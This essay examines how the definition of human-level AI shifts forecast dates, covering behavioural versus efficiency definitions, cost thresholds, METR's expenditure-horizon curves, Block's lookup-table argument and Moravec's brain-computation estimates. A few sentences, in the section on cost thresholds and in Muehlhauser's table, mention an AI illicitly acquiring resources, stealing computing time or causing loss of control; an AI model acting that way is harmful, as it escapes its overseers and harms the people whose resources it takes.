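# Defining human-level AI: what a machine can do, what it costs to do it, and how the choice moves the forecast date

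## Two meanings of "human-level"

Human-level AI can be defined by behaviour or by efficiency. Under the behavioural definition, which is common, a machine is human-level once it can do what humans do, whatever hardware, time or money it uses. The efficiency definition adds the requirement that the machine use no more resources than a human. A machine could meet the behavioural definition years before it meets the efficiency one, so two forecasters who agree completely about the technology may still publish different dates because they use different definitions.

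AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI may arrive and what it may do, has used both senses. A footnote to its *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives the stricter one, in which software is human-level if, for any behaviour a person is capable of, it "uses hardware as efficiently as the human brain". An older AI Impacts page about the term (2014) gives a looser definition, AI "which can reproduce everything a human can do, approximately", with no condition on hardware or price.

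AI Impacts needed the stricter version to estimate when "human-level hardware" would arrive, meaning hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain at a similar cost. If software used this hardware as well as the brain uses its own, the machine would do a person's tasks as efficiently as a brain does. AI Impacts added that better software could make up for worse hardware, or the reverse, so human-level AI might arrive before both had reached the brain's level.

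The board game Go offers a small example of that trade. In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2015) compared two Go programs of very different quality. MoGo, the better program, reached a given playing strength with enough hardware for 64 simulations. FatMan needed enough for 1,024 to play equally well, though each of its simulations probably took less computing. Someone watching the games could not tell which program was less efficient, and a behavioural definition treats them alike. Grace suggested that the same is true of software in general. If so, the first human-level AI could easily need much more hardware than a brain, or much less.

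"As efficiently as a human" has no definite meaning until someone names the resource. In the 2017 footnote the resource is computation, but it can also be money, energy or experience, meaning the amount of practice a learner needs before it can do something new. A machine may use little of one resource and a lot of another.

### At any cost and at human cost

When the resource is money, AI Impacts calls the two thresholds "human-level at any cost" and "human-level at human cost". Its example of the first is an AI that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year. A machine reaches the second only if it is as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations.

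The two thresholds are useful for different questions. AI Impacts ties the any-cost threshold to how people will respond to such a machine, and to the danger that it will acquire resources illicitly or cause destruction. A single machine could be enough for either, whatever its running cost. The human-cost threshold bears on AI replacing people in the labour market, on very fast economic growth, and on what AI Impacts calls legitimate AI development ramping up into an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. These changes need large numbers of machines, and employers would not replace office workers with machines that cost ten billion dollars a year each. The cost condition applies to "legitimate" development because a machine that steals its computing time does not have to be worth its price.

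Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, complained that people often imagine the two events as one, apparently because they have never separated the ideas. Grace thought the any-cost machine could plausibly come years earlier and should arguably be much less exciting economically.

### What else a definition has to settle

AI Impacts thinks a careful definition of "human-level" should specify several things, including running cost and which human characteristics count. Whether the machine looks like a person usually doesn't matter. A common requirement is that it have the economically valuable skills of a human, but AI Impacts sometimes uses "human-level" for a much smaller set, such as the ability to do AI research.

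It is also unclear what counts as reproducing a behaviour. Suppose AI replaces every hairdresser, and its haircuts are slightly worse in some respect but very cheap. If such a machine is not human-level, machines could take every human job without human-level AI arriving. If it is, the definition needs a limit on how much worse the haircuts can be. AI Impacts rejects the rule that a machine succeeds when buyers prefer its product to a human's, because many ordinary machines already meet it. In a 2014 post for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online group reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Grace notes that almost everyone used to work in farming, so if replacing most workers were the test, farm machinery might have been human-level AI long ago.

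Another question is how much a machine must reproduce. AI Impacts considers it too demanding to require that machines replace people in every economically useful skill. Some diners may always want a human waiter, for example, but very little else changes if that keeps a few waiters in work. AI Impacts leaves open what measure should set the bar instead. It also leaves open whether someone must have built a machine for it to count as "available", and whether people must be able to buy it in a particular market, quantity or price range.

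*The Relativity of AGI (2026)* treats difficulties like these as an objection to the whole idea. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a label with no agreed definition that often stands in for human-level AI.) People differ by upbringing, education and access to tools, and there is no standard set of tasks for comparing them with a machine, or fixed budget of resources to give each side. The paper concludes that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot support a theoretical definition. That seems right when the phrase is used without further detail. It is less of a problem for forecasting, where a sociological comparison is enough as long as the forecaster specifies who is being compared and on what terms.

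Luke Muehlhauser made an existing survey definition of human-level AI more precise in a study of AI timelines for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which he revised in 2016. The survey had defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. He put a number on each vague word, then changed the numbers to suit two narrower questions.

| | General milestone | Effects on jobs | Loss of control over AI |
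|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 95% of those on the US government's list | 70% | A chosen few, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation |
| Standard to match | Median worker | Median worker | 90th-percentile worker |
| Training time | 6 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| Highest cost allowed | 10,000 times the worker's | The same as the worker's | Any |

The bottom row, like AI Impacts, uses the human-cost threshold for questions about jobs and the any-cost threshold for questions about danger. The general milestone falls between the two. A machine that costs 9,000 times as much as an accountant would meet it without yet threatening accountants' jobs. Muehlhauser also noted that few forecasters had defined their targets nearly this precisely, so he did not know how to combine forecasts that might concern "radically different things".

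### Narrow and broad definitions

Definitions of human-level AI range from narrow ones, which cover few human skills, perhaps only coding or AI research, to broad ones, which cover nearly all of them. *A Definition of AGI (2025)* covers cognitive abilities that well-educated individuals commonly have, and leaves out motor skills and specialised, economically valuable know-how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI (2026)* divides cognition into ten faculties and compares a system with a sample of people on each. A system might beat the sample's median on some faculties and fall below it on others, so a forecaster would have to decide in advance whether that counts as human-level.

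Adding skills to a definition of human-level AI can only postpone the date or leave it unchanged, because a machine that must match people at every skill on a list reaches the milestone when it matches them at the last one. The length of any delay depends on how unevenly the skills develop. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner expects that there could be big gaps between the dates when different definitions of AGI are met, because AI capabilities have turned out to be jagged, strong in some areas and weak in others. She has argued that the differences between definitions once looked harmless because smooth progress from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp to that of a human would have satisfied all of them at about the same time.

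Grace's other complaint in the 2015 post was that this unevenness makes the term "human-level" misleading. Skills develop at different rates, so by the time a machine has the last of the human skills, it will be far better than people at many of the others. A "human-level" AI built in 2015, for example, would have been far better than any human at arithmetic. The term suggests a machine that competes with people on an even footing, but on a broad definition it describes a machine at least as good as a person at everything, which most people would call extremely superhuman. Muehlhauser expected AI to "woosh" past milestones of this kind, unless the skills most relevant to improving AI came last.

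AI Impacts considered defining "human-level" as competitive with a human, stronger at some things and weaker at others, but thought this was hard to do in a meaningful way. A company may pay more for a microscope than for an employee, yet a microscope has no agency and no tendency to put everyone out of work. AI Impacts therefore kept "at least as good as a human", but warned that the effects people predict from human-level AI may begin before any machine technically qualifies. A member of the 2014 reading group similarly argued that systems with serious deficiencies could still be extremely dangerous, so whether a machine can do everything a person can is the wrong test. Another member answered that broadly human capabilities might not be necessary for concern but were sufficient.

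### The definitions as two curves

Plotting performance against spending makes the difference between the behavioural and efficiency definitions exact. In July 2026 METR, which measures the abilities of AI agents, published a catalogue of capability metrics based on two such curves. For a given task, s_A(x) is the score the AI achieves with a budget of x, and s_H(x) is the score a human achieves with the same budget. The budget can be in money, time or tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process and vendors charge for), as long as both curves use the same unit. Ideally x includes every cost, from the human's wages or the AI's running cost to the computing that an experiment uses.

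Now choose a human score S, and let x_H be the smallest sum that buys it from a person.

- Behavioural definition: s_A(x) is at least S for some x, however large.
- Efficiency definition: s_A(x) is at least S for some x no greater than x_H.

Any system that meets the second condition also meets the first, so the efficiency date can coincide with the behavioural date or follow it, and cannot precede it. If x_A is the smallest sum that buys the score S from the AI, the cost ratio is k = x_A / x_H. The system is human-level at human cost when k is 1 or less. (METR turns the fraction the other way up, so that higher numbers are better for the AI.)

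In an example with invented numbers, the task is to find the errors in a set of company accounts, with scores out of 100.

| Spending | Human score | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5 | 44 |
| $100 | 30 | 56 |
| $1,000 | 80 | 68 |
| $10,000 | 90 | 80 |
| $100,000 | 92 | 82 |

Suppose a human audit costs $1,000 and scores 80. An AI that also scores 80 but costs $10,000 per audit meets the behavioural definition and fails the efficiency definition, because it costs ten times as much as the human (k = 10).

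A different choice of S changes the verdict. A person needs $100 to score 30, and the AI scores higher for $10, so for rough work it is already human-level at human cost. At a score of 90 the AI fails both tests, because its curve has flattened and raising spending from $10,000 to $100,000 adds only two points. Calling this system "human-level at accounts" would be true, half true or false, depending on how thorough an audit the speaker had in mind.

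METR also draws its agent curves rising fast and then levelling off, because it thinks this describes most tasks today. On such tasks, agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones. METR (2026) proposed measuring agents by the budget at which the curves cross, which it calls the expenditure horizon. It tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, to speed up the training by 1%. METR then ran six AI agents on the same problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but METR found no improvement when it rechecked their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated that the crossing points lay between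 $0 and $3,000, beyond which human labour was the better buy.

METR describes the human side of this comparison as highly uncertain. It also suspects that its set-up was wasteful, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects the crossing point to disappear eventually. If agents beat people at every budget, the curves would not meet, but the cost ratio could still be calculated.

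### The wait between the two thresholds

Suppose that an AI has just reached the human score for the first time, at k times the human's cost. How long until it does the same work at the human's cost? Let the cost of that score fall by a factor of d each year, and let the human's cost stay put. After t years the cost ratio is k / d^t. The AI reaches human cost when this equals 1, that is, when d^t = k. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

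t = ln(k) / ln(d).

If k is 1 or less at the outset there is no wait, and the AI passes both thresholds together.

For a slow d, we can assume that only hardware improves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, which makes d roughly 1.5. For a fast d, we can use the price of a fixed result, which also reflects better software and more competition. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

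| Yearly fall in cost | Wait if k = 10 | Wait if k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1.5 | 5.7 years | 17 years |
| d = 5 | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| d = 10 | 1 year | 3 years |

The invented auditor, with k = 10, would reach human cost in one to six years. A machine at Muehlhauser's ceiling of 10,000 times human cost would take 23 years at the slow rate and just under six at d = 5.

Grace's rough 2015 estimate provides a check on the slow row. In discussing how cheap hardware must be before someone builds human-level AI with it, Grace estimated that the price would take around fifteen years to fall from a million dollars to a thousand. With a k of 1,000, this implies a d of about 1.6. AI Impacts used a logarithm of the same form in 2017 to estimate when human-level hardware would arrive.

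The wait depends on the logarithm of k, so an error in k has a limited effect. Each extra factor of ten in k adds 5.7 years at the slow rate and 1.4 years at d = 5. An error in d matters more because it scales the whole wait. d is also hard to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices on one science benchmark fell by a factor of 1.7 a year for the weakest group of models and 31 a year for the strongest.

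The value of k depends on how much developers are willing to spend to be first. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as any fixed level of performance became cheaper. A developer who spends more can reach the human score sooner, but k will then be larger. The wait between the any-cost date and the human-cost date grows because the any-cost date has moved earlier, while the human-cost date may not have moved.

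AI Impacts was wary of drawing conclusions about this delay. It observed that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short delay. But some do cost more, and an early human-level system might also be much slower than a person. The formula covers only money, so a machine that costs the same as a lawyer but takes a year to write each letter would have k = 1, even though it would be too slow to replace the lawyer.

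The definition is the same throughout the table, so the spread from one year to seventeen comes from uncertainty about two numbers. A wide estimate is different from a broad definition, but the terms are easy to confuse. In 2017, AI Impacts gave 60% of the weight to "narrower" estimates of human-level hardware and 40% to "broader" ones. Those words describe ranges for the brain's computing power per dollar, not the number of human skills a machine must have. A wider estimate extends a forecast towards both earlier and later dates. Better measurement can narrow the estimate, but it cannot settle whether the definition should include a skill such as waiting tables.

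## A machine that answers from a giant table: is behaviour enough?

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known behavioural standard for machine intelligence in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell. Turing wanted to ask whether a machine could pass this test instead of asking "Can machines think?" He treated passing as enough to show thought but not as necessary for it, since a machine might think so differently from a human that the judge could identify it.

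Turing's test doesn't limit the resources a machine may use. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play the game well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. The storage figure was part of his forecast and not a requirement of the test, so a machine that needed a billion times as much storage to play equally well would also pass.

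### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could pass without any intelligence at all. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, began by improving the definition he meant to attack. Judges can be gullible, and a machine might pass once by luck. So he took the behaviourist, who defines mental abilities by what a creature does or could do, to mean that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. Then he described a machine that has this capacity:

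1. Fix the length of the test at, say, an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. A very large team of programmers lists the conversations in which the machine's half is sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
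4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

The machine can reply to anything, but it does so only by matching strings. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

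Block argued that the same method would work for a robot, because eyes and ears that register only a finite amount of detail can receive only finitely many inputs in a given time. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) that Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so each stored reply would also need its own delays.

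Savova and Peshkin (2007), in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?*, objected that sensible replies depend on a changing world, so nobody could fix them in advance. Block had already suggested avoiding this problem by having the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. He also defended the fixed time limit by pointing out that people die, so no human could pass a five-hundred-year test either.

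### How fast the table grows

Block borrowed an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed "utterly arbitrarily" that 10^15 of them make sense. If each of the n sentences in a conversation can be any of these, the number of possible conversations is

N = (10^15)^n = 10^(15n).

Block thought an hour of conversation would take perhaps 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations. He also described a smaller machine that stores a branching tree, with one reply for each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's sentences, half of the total, then add branches, so N = 10^(7.5n). For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms by the usual estimate.

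| Sentences | Time at Block's pace | Full list | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 minutes | 10^30 | 10^15 |
| 6 | 3.6 minutes | 10^90 | 10^45 |
| 12 | 7.2 minutes | 10^180 | 10^90 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 10^1500 | 10^750 |

By the sixth sentence, the full list has more entries than the universe has atoms, and the tree passes that number by the twelfth. Block's figure is arbitrary, but a smaller one would make little difference. If the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, a tree for an hour's conversation would still have 10^150 branches.

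Block did not see these numbers as a problem, because he took behaviourism as a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a machine that is merely logically possible can refute such a claim. He added that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the tapes could fit in a space the size of a human head.

### Replies that appeal to resources

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber granted that the machine was logically possible and looked for the smallest addition to the definition that would exclude it. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) added the condition that a machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, as Block's table does. He thought this amounted to a ban on memorising the answers.

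A judge who sees only typed replies cannot inspect the machine's storage, but physics limits how much it could have. Shieber imagined storing one bit in every region of space about 10^-35 metres across, the smallest scale at which he thought storage conceivable, and rounded the total for the universe up to 10^200 bits. The table doubles in size with each bit of information in the conversation, so it would fill that storage after log2(10^200), or roughly 670, bits of conversation. At about five bits per English word, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the table would outgrow the universe's capacity within five minutes.

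Seven years later, *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) put the limit at 37 seconds. Signals would take billions of years to cross a table as large as the universe, and allowing for this delay lowered the limit to about 27 seconds. For a machine one mile in radius, with a more reasonable terabit of storage per cubic centimetre, the limit would be 5.6 seconds.

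This reasoning has a gap if the judge holds only one conversation, because a small table might happen to contain it. Shieber therefore treated the tests as random samples from all possible conversations. If a machine can handle no more than half of those conversations, then by his figures its chance of succeeding in more than three-quarters of 100 random tests is about 1 in 500. With 1,000 tests, the chance is about 1 in 10^27. Shieber claimed only to have defeated Block's argument against the Turing test, and left open whether a different argument might succeed.

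Hector Levesque, another computer scientist, used arithmetic to challenge John Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) replaced Chinese with sums. Someone who cannot add must use a rulebook to total twenty ten-digit numbers. A rulebook that listed every answer would need 10^200 entries, but the universe has only about 10^100 atoms, even on Levesque's generous count. Another rulebook, the size of a pamphlet, contains a 10-by-10 table for adding single digits and instructions for working through the columns and carrying. Levesque argued that anyone who memorises this one has learned to add. He concluded that only very simple behaviour can be faked, and that an unrestricted conversation in Chinese is much harder to fake than a sum.

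Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, used the table to argue against the claim that no computer could pass the Turing test. He assumed that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A table of all such conversations is finite, so a computer could in principle pass by looking up its replies. Anyone who still says it is impossible must mean that it would take too many resources. Complexity theory, the study of such resources, usually counts a problem as feasible if the resources it needs grow polynomially with its size n, such as n^2, and as infeasible if they grow exponentially, such as 2^n.

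Some critics of Searle go further and say that a compact program that passed the Turing test would have a mind, because nothing so small could pass without concepts and the ability to learn and reason. Aaronson found this extremely interesting, since it would make the difference between polynomial and exponential growth part of what separates minds from other things, but he was reluctant to take a position on it.

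The AI researcher Pei Wang makes scarcity part of the definition of intelligence, which he describes as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. An intelligent system in this sense has limited computing power, must respond in real time and has to cope with situations that nobody prepared it for. Block's machine does not qualify, because it has all the answers before the test begins and never learns anything. Wang's definition doesn't say how much computing power is too much, though. Resources are insufficient relative to the problems a system faces, so a machine with a million times the brain's computing power could still run short. (François Chollet's definition, based on how efficiently a system learns new skills, also concerns a resource, but mainly experience.)

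### How strict a limit the table supports

Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it, and he objected that the machine's processing is too simple. He was not arguing for a limit on the resources a machine may use. If matter were infinitely divisible, the table could take up no more room than a brain, and Block would still call it unintelligent. He also imagined Martians who behave as we do but whose minds reflect different engineering choices, some of which save effort in one place but require more computation in another. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

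Block rejected a suggestion by the philosopher Daniel Dennett to add the condition that an intelligent system must avoid an exponential explosion of search. He replied that this conceded his point that behaviour is not enough, since it is a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also found it ambiguous. If the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, a version of his machine might qualify, and if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not. He expected other counterexamples too, such as a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Simulating a year would mean solving the same equations as simulating an hour, only more times. Block thought this computer was arguably not intelligent either, although Shieber reports that Block later said a related claim, about simulating a person's psychology, went too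 far.

I think Shieber has the stronger case that the clause is not arbitrary, because memorisation is exactly what makes the table seem stupid.

But the resulting limit is very loose. By his formula, if a brain stores one bit at each of its roughly 10^14 synapses, a table of that size would last 2.8 seconds. A table a million times larger would last four seconds. So even a machine that used a million times as much storage as the brain could not get through an hour by looking up its answers, and the case against the table gives no reason to call that machine unintelligent.

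Complexity theory is no stricter, because it ignores constant factors. A program that takes a million times n^2 steps has polynomial growth, just like one that takes n^2 steps. Aaronson explains "efficient" in a footnote in terms of the brain's neurons and synapses, which is close to AI Impacts' efficiency definition. But he was describing what it would mean for the brain to be an efficient computer, and his example of an inefficient one is a table of size 10^(10^20).

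Levesque's argument is even a reason to reject a strict limit. He imagined a third rulebook, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The device has 10^20 entries, about the most he thought anyone could build, though a pamphlet could do the same job. Levesque still counted its user as adding, because the method extends easily to longer lists.

A storage limit can also let through machines that Block would want to exclude. He suggested combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. People in a long test get bored and stop listening, so a machine that only had to converse as well as they do might need much less than a full table. Shieber's calculation applies to machines with a full table and doesn't show how well such a hybrid would do.

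Requiring a machine to be as efficient as a person therefore needs a separate argument. One is AI Impacts' economic point about the human-cost threshold and jobs, which supports requiring equal cost, but only for paid work. Another is that the brain produces human behaviour with about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, so a machine that needs far more must have worse hardware or software. This gives engineers a useful benchmark, but a machine that falls short of it might still do everything a person can.

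The behaviourist replies to both arguments that something can think even if it is expensive to run. If someone's brain turned out to use as much power as a small town, nobody would conclude that the person had never thought. Making intelligence depend on cost would also have the odd result that a fall in the price of electricity could make a machine intelligent without any change in the machine.

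Some critics dispute Block's claim that the table is unintelligent, or his view that its inner workings show this. McDermott argued that if a program can model the human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table that gives the same replies. Anyone who credits the program with mental states should then be willing to credit the table with them too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues instead that the machine's use of language, rather than its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

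## Moravec's 1998 estimate: rating the brain by the software that matches it

Anyone who requires a machine to be as efficient as a brain needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec based his on computer vision. He estimated how powerful a computer must be to do the job of one small, well-understood piece of nervous tissue, then scaled that figure up to the whole brain. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

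### From the retina to the whole brain

The tissue was the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that turns light into nerve signals. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting edges and motion in one small patch of the image. Moravec took the retina to process about ten images a second, and robot vision programs to need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The rest is multiplication:

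1. A million detections at 100 instructions each make 100 million instructions per image.
2. Ten images a second make a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue's special chips were equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess at 1/30 efficiency, and concluded that the result supported his estimate.

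This is a weak check, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain were equivalent to a billion MIPS, the same reasoning would give an efficiency of 1/300, which seems no less plausible. Later chess programs could play at Kasparov's level on a 1990s desktop computer, which would make the estimated efficiency far lower.

In a comment published with the article, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical of the brain. He also preferred to scale up by the number of neurons, and the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. This would reduce the estimate to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might be too small by one or two orders of magnitude, but his neuron counts imply that it is too large. His rough count of signals between groups of neurons gave a figure higher than Moravec's, 10 billion MIPS.

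Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size. He saw little use in counting signals: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it."

### What the price condition did to the date

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to be more than powerful enough to match a brain within a decade. But he thought nobody would use such a valuable machine to replace one person when people were plentiful. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". He expected computers with that power at that price in the 2020s, and in homes before 2030. The price condition therefore moved his date from about 2008 to the 2020s, with no change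 in his estimate of the brain's computing power.

He made the same point with invented numbers in a reply to the economist Robin Hanson. In his example, $100,000 a year buys a computer that does 100 MIPS in year 1, and the cost of computing halves every year. The same money buys 100 million MIPS in year 20. A researcher who spends $10 million a year on computing has that much power in year 14, but Moravec noted that few applications would be worth $10 million a year, so most users would wait several more years. The delay is 6.6 years by the formula for the wait between the any-cost and human-cost thresholds, since $10 million is 100 times $100,000.

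Moravec's own forecasts changed with the price he had in mind. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounted three of them.

| When he made it | Operations per second | Basis | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain | A project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by neuron count | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
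| 1990s | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Between 1974 and the mid-1980s, the forecast date moved about 40 years later, mostly because the assumed budget was smaller. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, as Moravec thought it had for decades after the war, a tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computing power adds less than seven years, while cutting the budget from $3 billion to $10,000 adds about 36.

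The last forecast put the required computing per dollar a hundred times higher than the one before it had, but the date hardly changed. Moravec explained that computing costs had begun to fall faster.

### What better vision code does to the brain's rating

Moravec rated people, animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behaviour. He thought a computer of 100 million MIPS could imitate a human, but that a human working as a general-purpose calculator manages less than a millionth of one MIPS. The rating therefore does not imply that a person could mimic the computer in return. It measures what a programmer would need to replace a brain and does not count anything that happens inside one.

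Moravec's method creates a problem for AI Impacts' efficiency definition. To apply the definition to an edge-detection program, we would compare the computing the program uses with the computing the retina does. But Moravec set the retina's figure equal to whatever the program uses, so the program would count as equally efficient even if it needed ten times as much computing.

If a programmer found a way to detect an edge in 10 instructions instead of 100, the retina's rating would fall to 100 MIPS and the brain's to 10 million, even though the brain itself would be the same. To turn a rating into a date, we can start from the last computer in Moravec's data, a 1997 model that provided about 119 MIPS per $1,000. A $1,000 machine needs log2(R / 119) doublings to reach a brain rating of R MIPS, which is 19.7 doublings for Moravec's own figure of 100 million. He thought the doubling time had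 been 18 months in the 1980s and had since fallen to 12.

| Instructions per detection | Retina (MIPS) | Brain (MIPS) | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 million | 2013 | 2022 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 million | 2017 | 2027 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 billion | 2020 | 2032 |

Each factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 years at the faster rate and five years at the slower one. Moravec forecast the 2020s, which was later than his 12-month doubling time implied.

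The earlier date in the top row could be a better forecast only if programmers can replace the rest of the brain with equally good code, and one improved edge detector is little evidence that they can. Moravec's method multiplies the saving by 100,000, which extends it to language, memory and planning, although nobody in 1998 had written software that matched the brain at any of these.

One could defend the rating by reading "smallest computer needed" as the smallest that could ever do the job, whether or not anyone knows how to program it. The brain's rating would then be fixed, and better code would only correct the estimate. In a later version of the argument, quoted by the Foresight Institute, Moravec wrote that efficient software needs "at least" 100 instructions per detection, so he may have seen little room for improvement. On this reading, though, software would be as efficient as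 the brain only if no better program were possible, which is a much harder test than AI Impacts seems to have intended. An estimate based on communication within the brain, like the one AI Impacts used in 2017, avoids the problem because it does not depend on code.

The rating also depends on which behaviour the software has to copy. In a 2020 report for Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), Joseph Carlsmith pointed out that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks that predict the signals individual retinal cells send. Scaled up to a whole retina, they would need 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Multiplying by Moravec's factor of 100,000 gives 10^18 to 10^19 for the whole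 brain, which would delay the forecast date by 13 to 17 years even if computing power doubled every year.

Carlsmith gave these numbers little weight, partly because the networks may use far more computing than the retina's job requires. His main range for the brain was 10^13 to 10^17. But the tasks also differ, since Moravec's program has to find the edges in a picture, while the networks have to reproduce the nerve signals.

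### Bostrom's two figures

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the assumption about software explicit. He used Moravec's 10^14 operations a second as a lower figure and calculated an upper one from the brain's parts, multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10^17. He then asked when the world's best supercomputer would reach each figure. In December 1997, the best one ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second.

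| Operations per second | What the software does | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | Imitates groups of about 1,000 neurons efficiently | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 | Simulates every neuron | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom thought the true requirement could be well below 10^17, because the brain seems highly redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise. If anything, he expected the retina to be less redundant than the rest of the brain, since evolution has probably optimised low-level tasks like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought.

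But a programmer can replace 1,000 neurons with a short piece of code only after finding out what they do. Bostrom warned that researchers might not be able to find this out until someone had built a whole artificial brain neuron by neuron. In that case the first human-level machine would need hardware near the upper figure, and 10^14 would be enough only for its successors. Moravec's estimate could then be correct for good software but give too early a date for the first human-level machine. Bostrom expected researchers to find at least some shortcuts along the way, so he thought his upper dates might be slightly late.

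The choice of brain figure moves Bostrom's date by 11 or 16 years, depending on the doubling time. The price of the computer matters about as much. For the same 10^14 operations, Bostrom gave 2004–2008 because he was estimating when the best supercomputer would reach that figure, while Moravec gave the 2020s because he was estimating when a $1,000 machine would. Bostrom added that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to computers of that size.

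Moravec forecast the software separately. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years, until roughly 2012, to learn enough about how the brain works for programmers to imitate it.

### How the hardware forecast turned out

Moravec was about right on speed. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, released in 2025, performs 104.8 trillion operations a second and has a list price of $1,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090*. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1997, so this is close to $1,000 in the 1997 dollars of Moravec's forecast. The previous model, from 2022, already performed about 82 trillion, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia announces the RTX 50-series, led by the $1,999 RTX 5090*. The comparison is rough, since a graphics card reaches these speeds only on work it can split into many parallel pieces, and it needs the rest of a computer to run.

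Moravec was much too optimistic about memory. Allowing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, he estimated that a humanlike machine would need 100 million megabytes. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* page lists 32 gigabytes of memory, about 3,000 times less.

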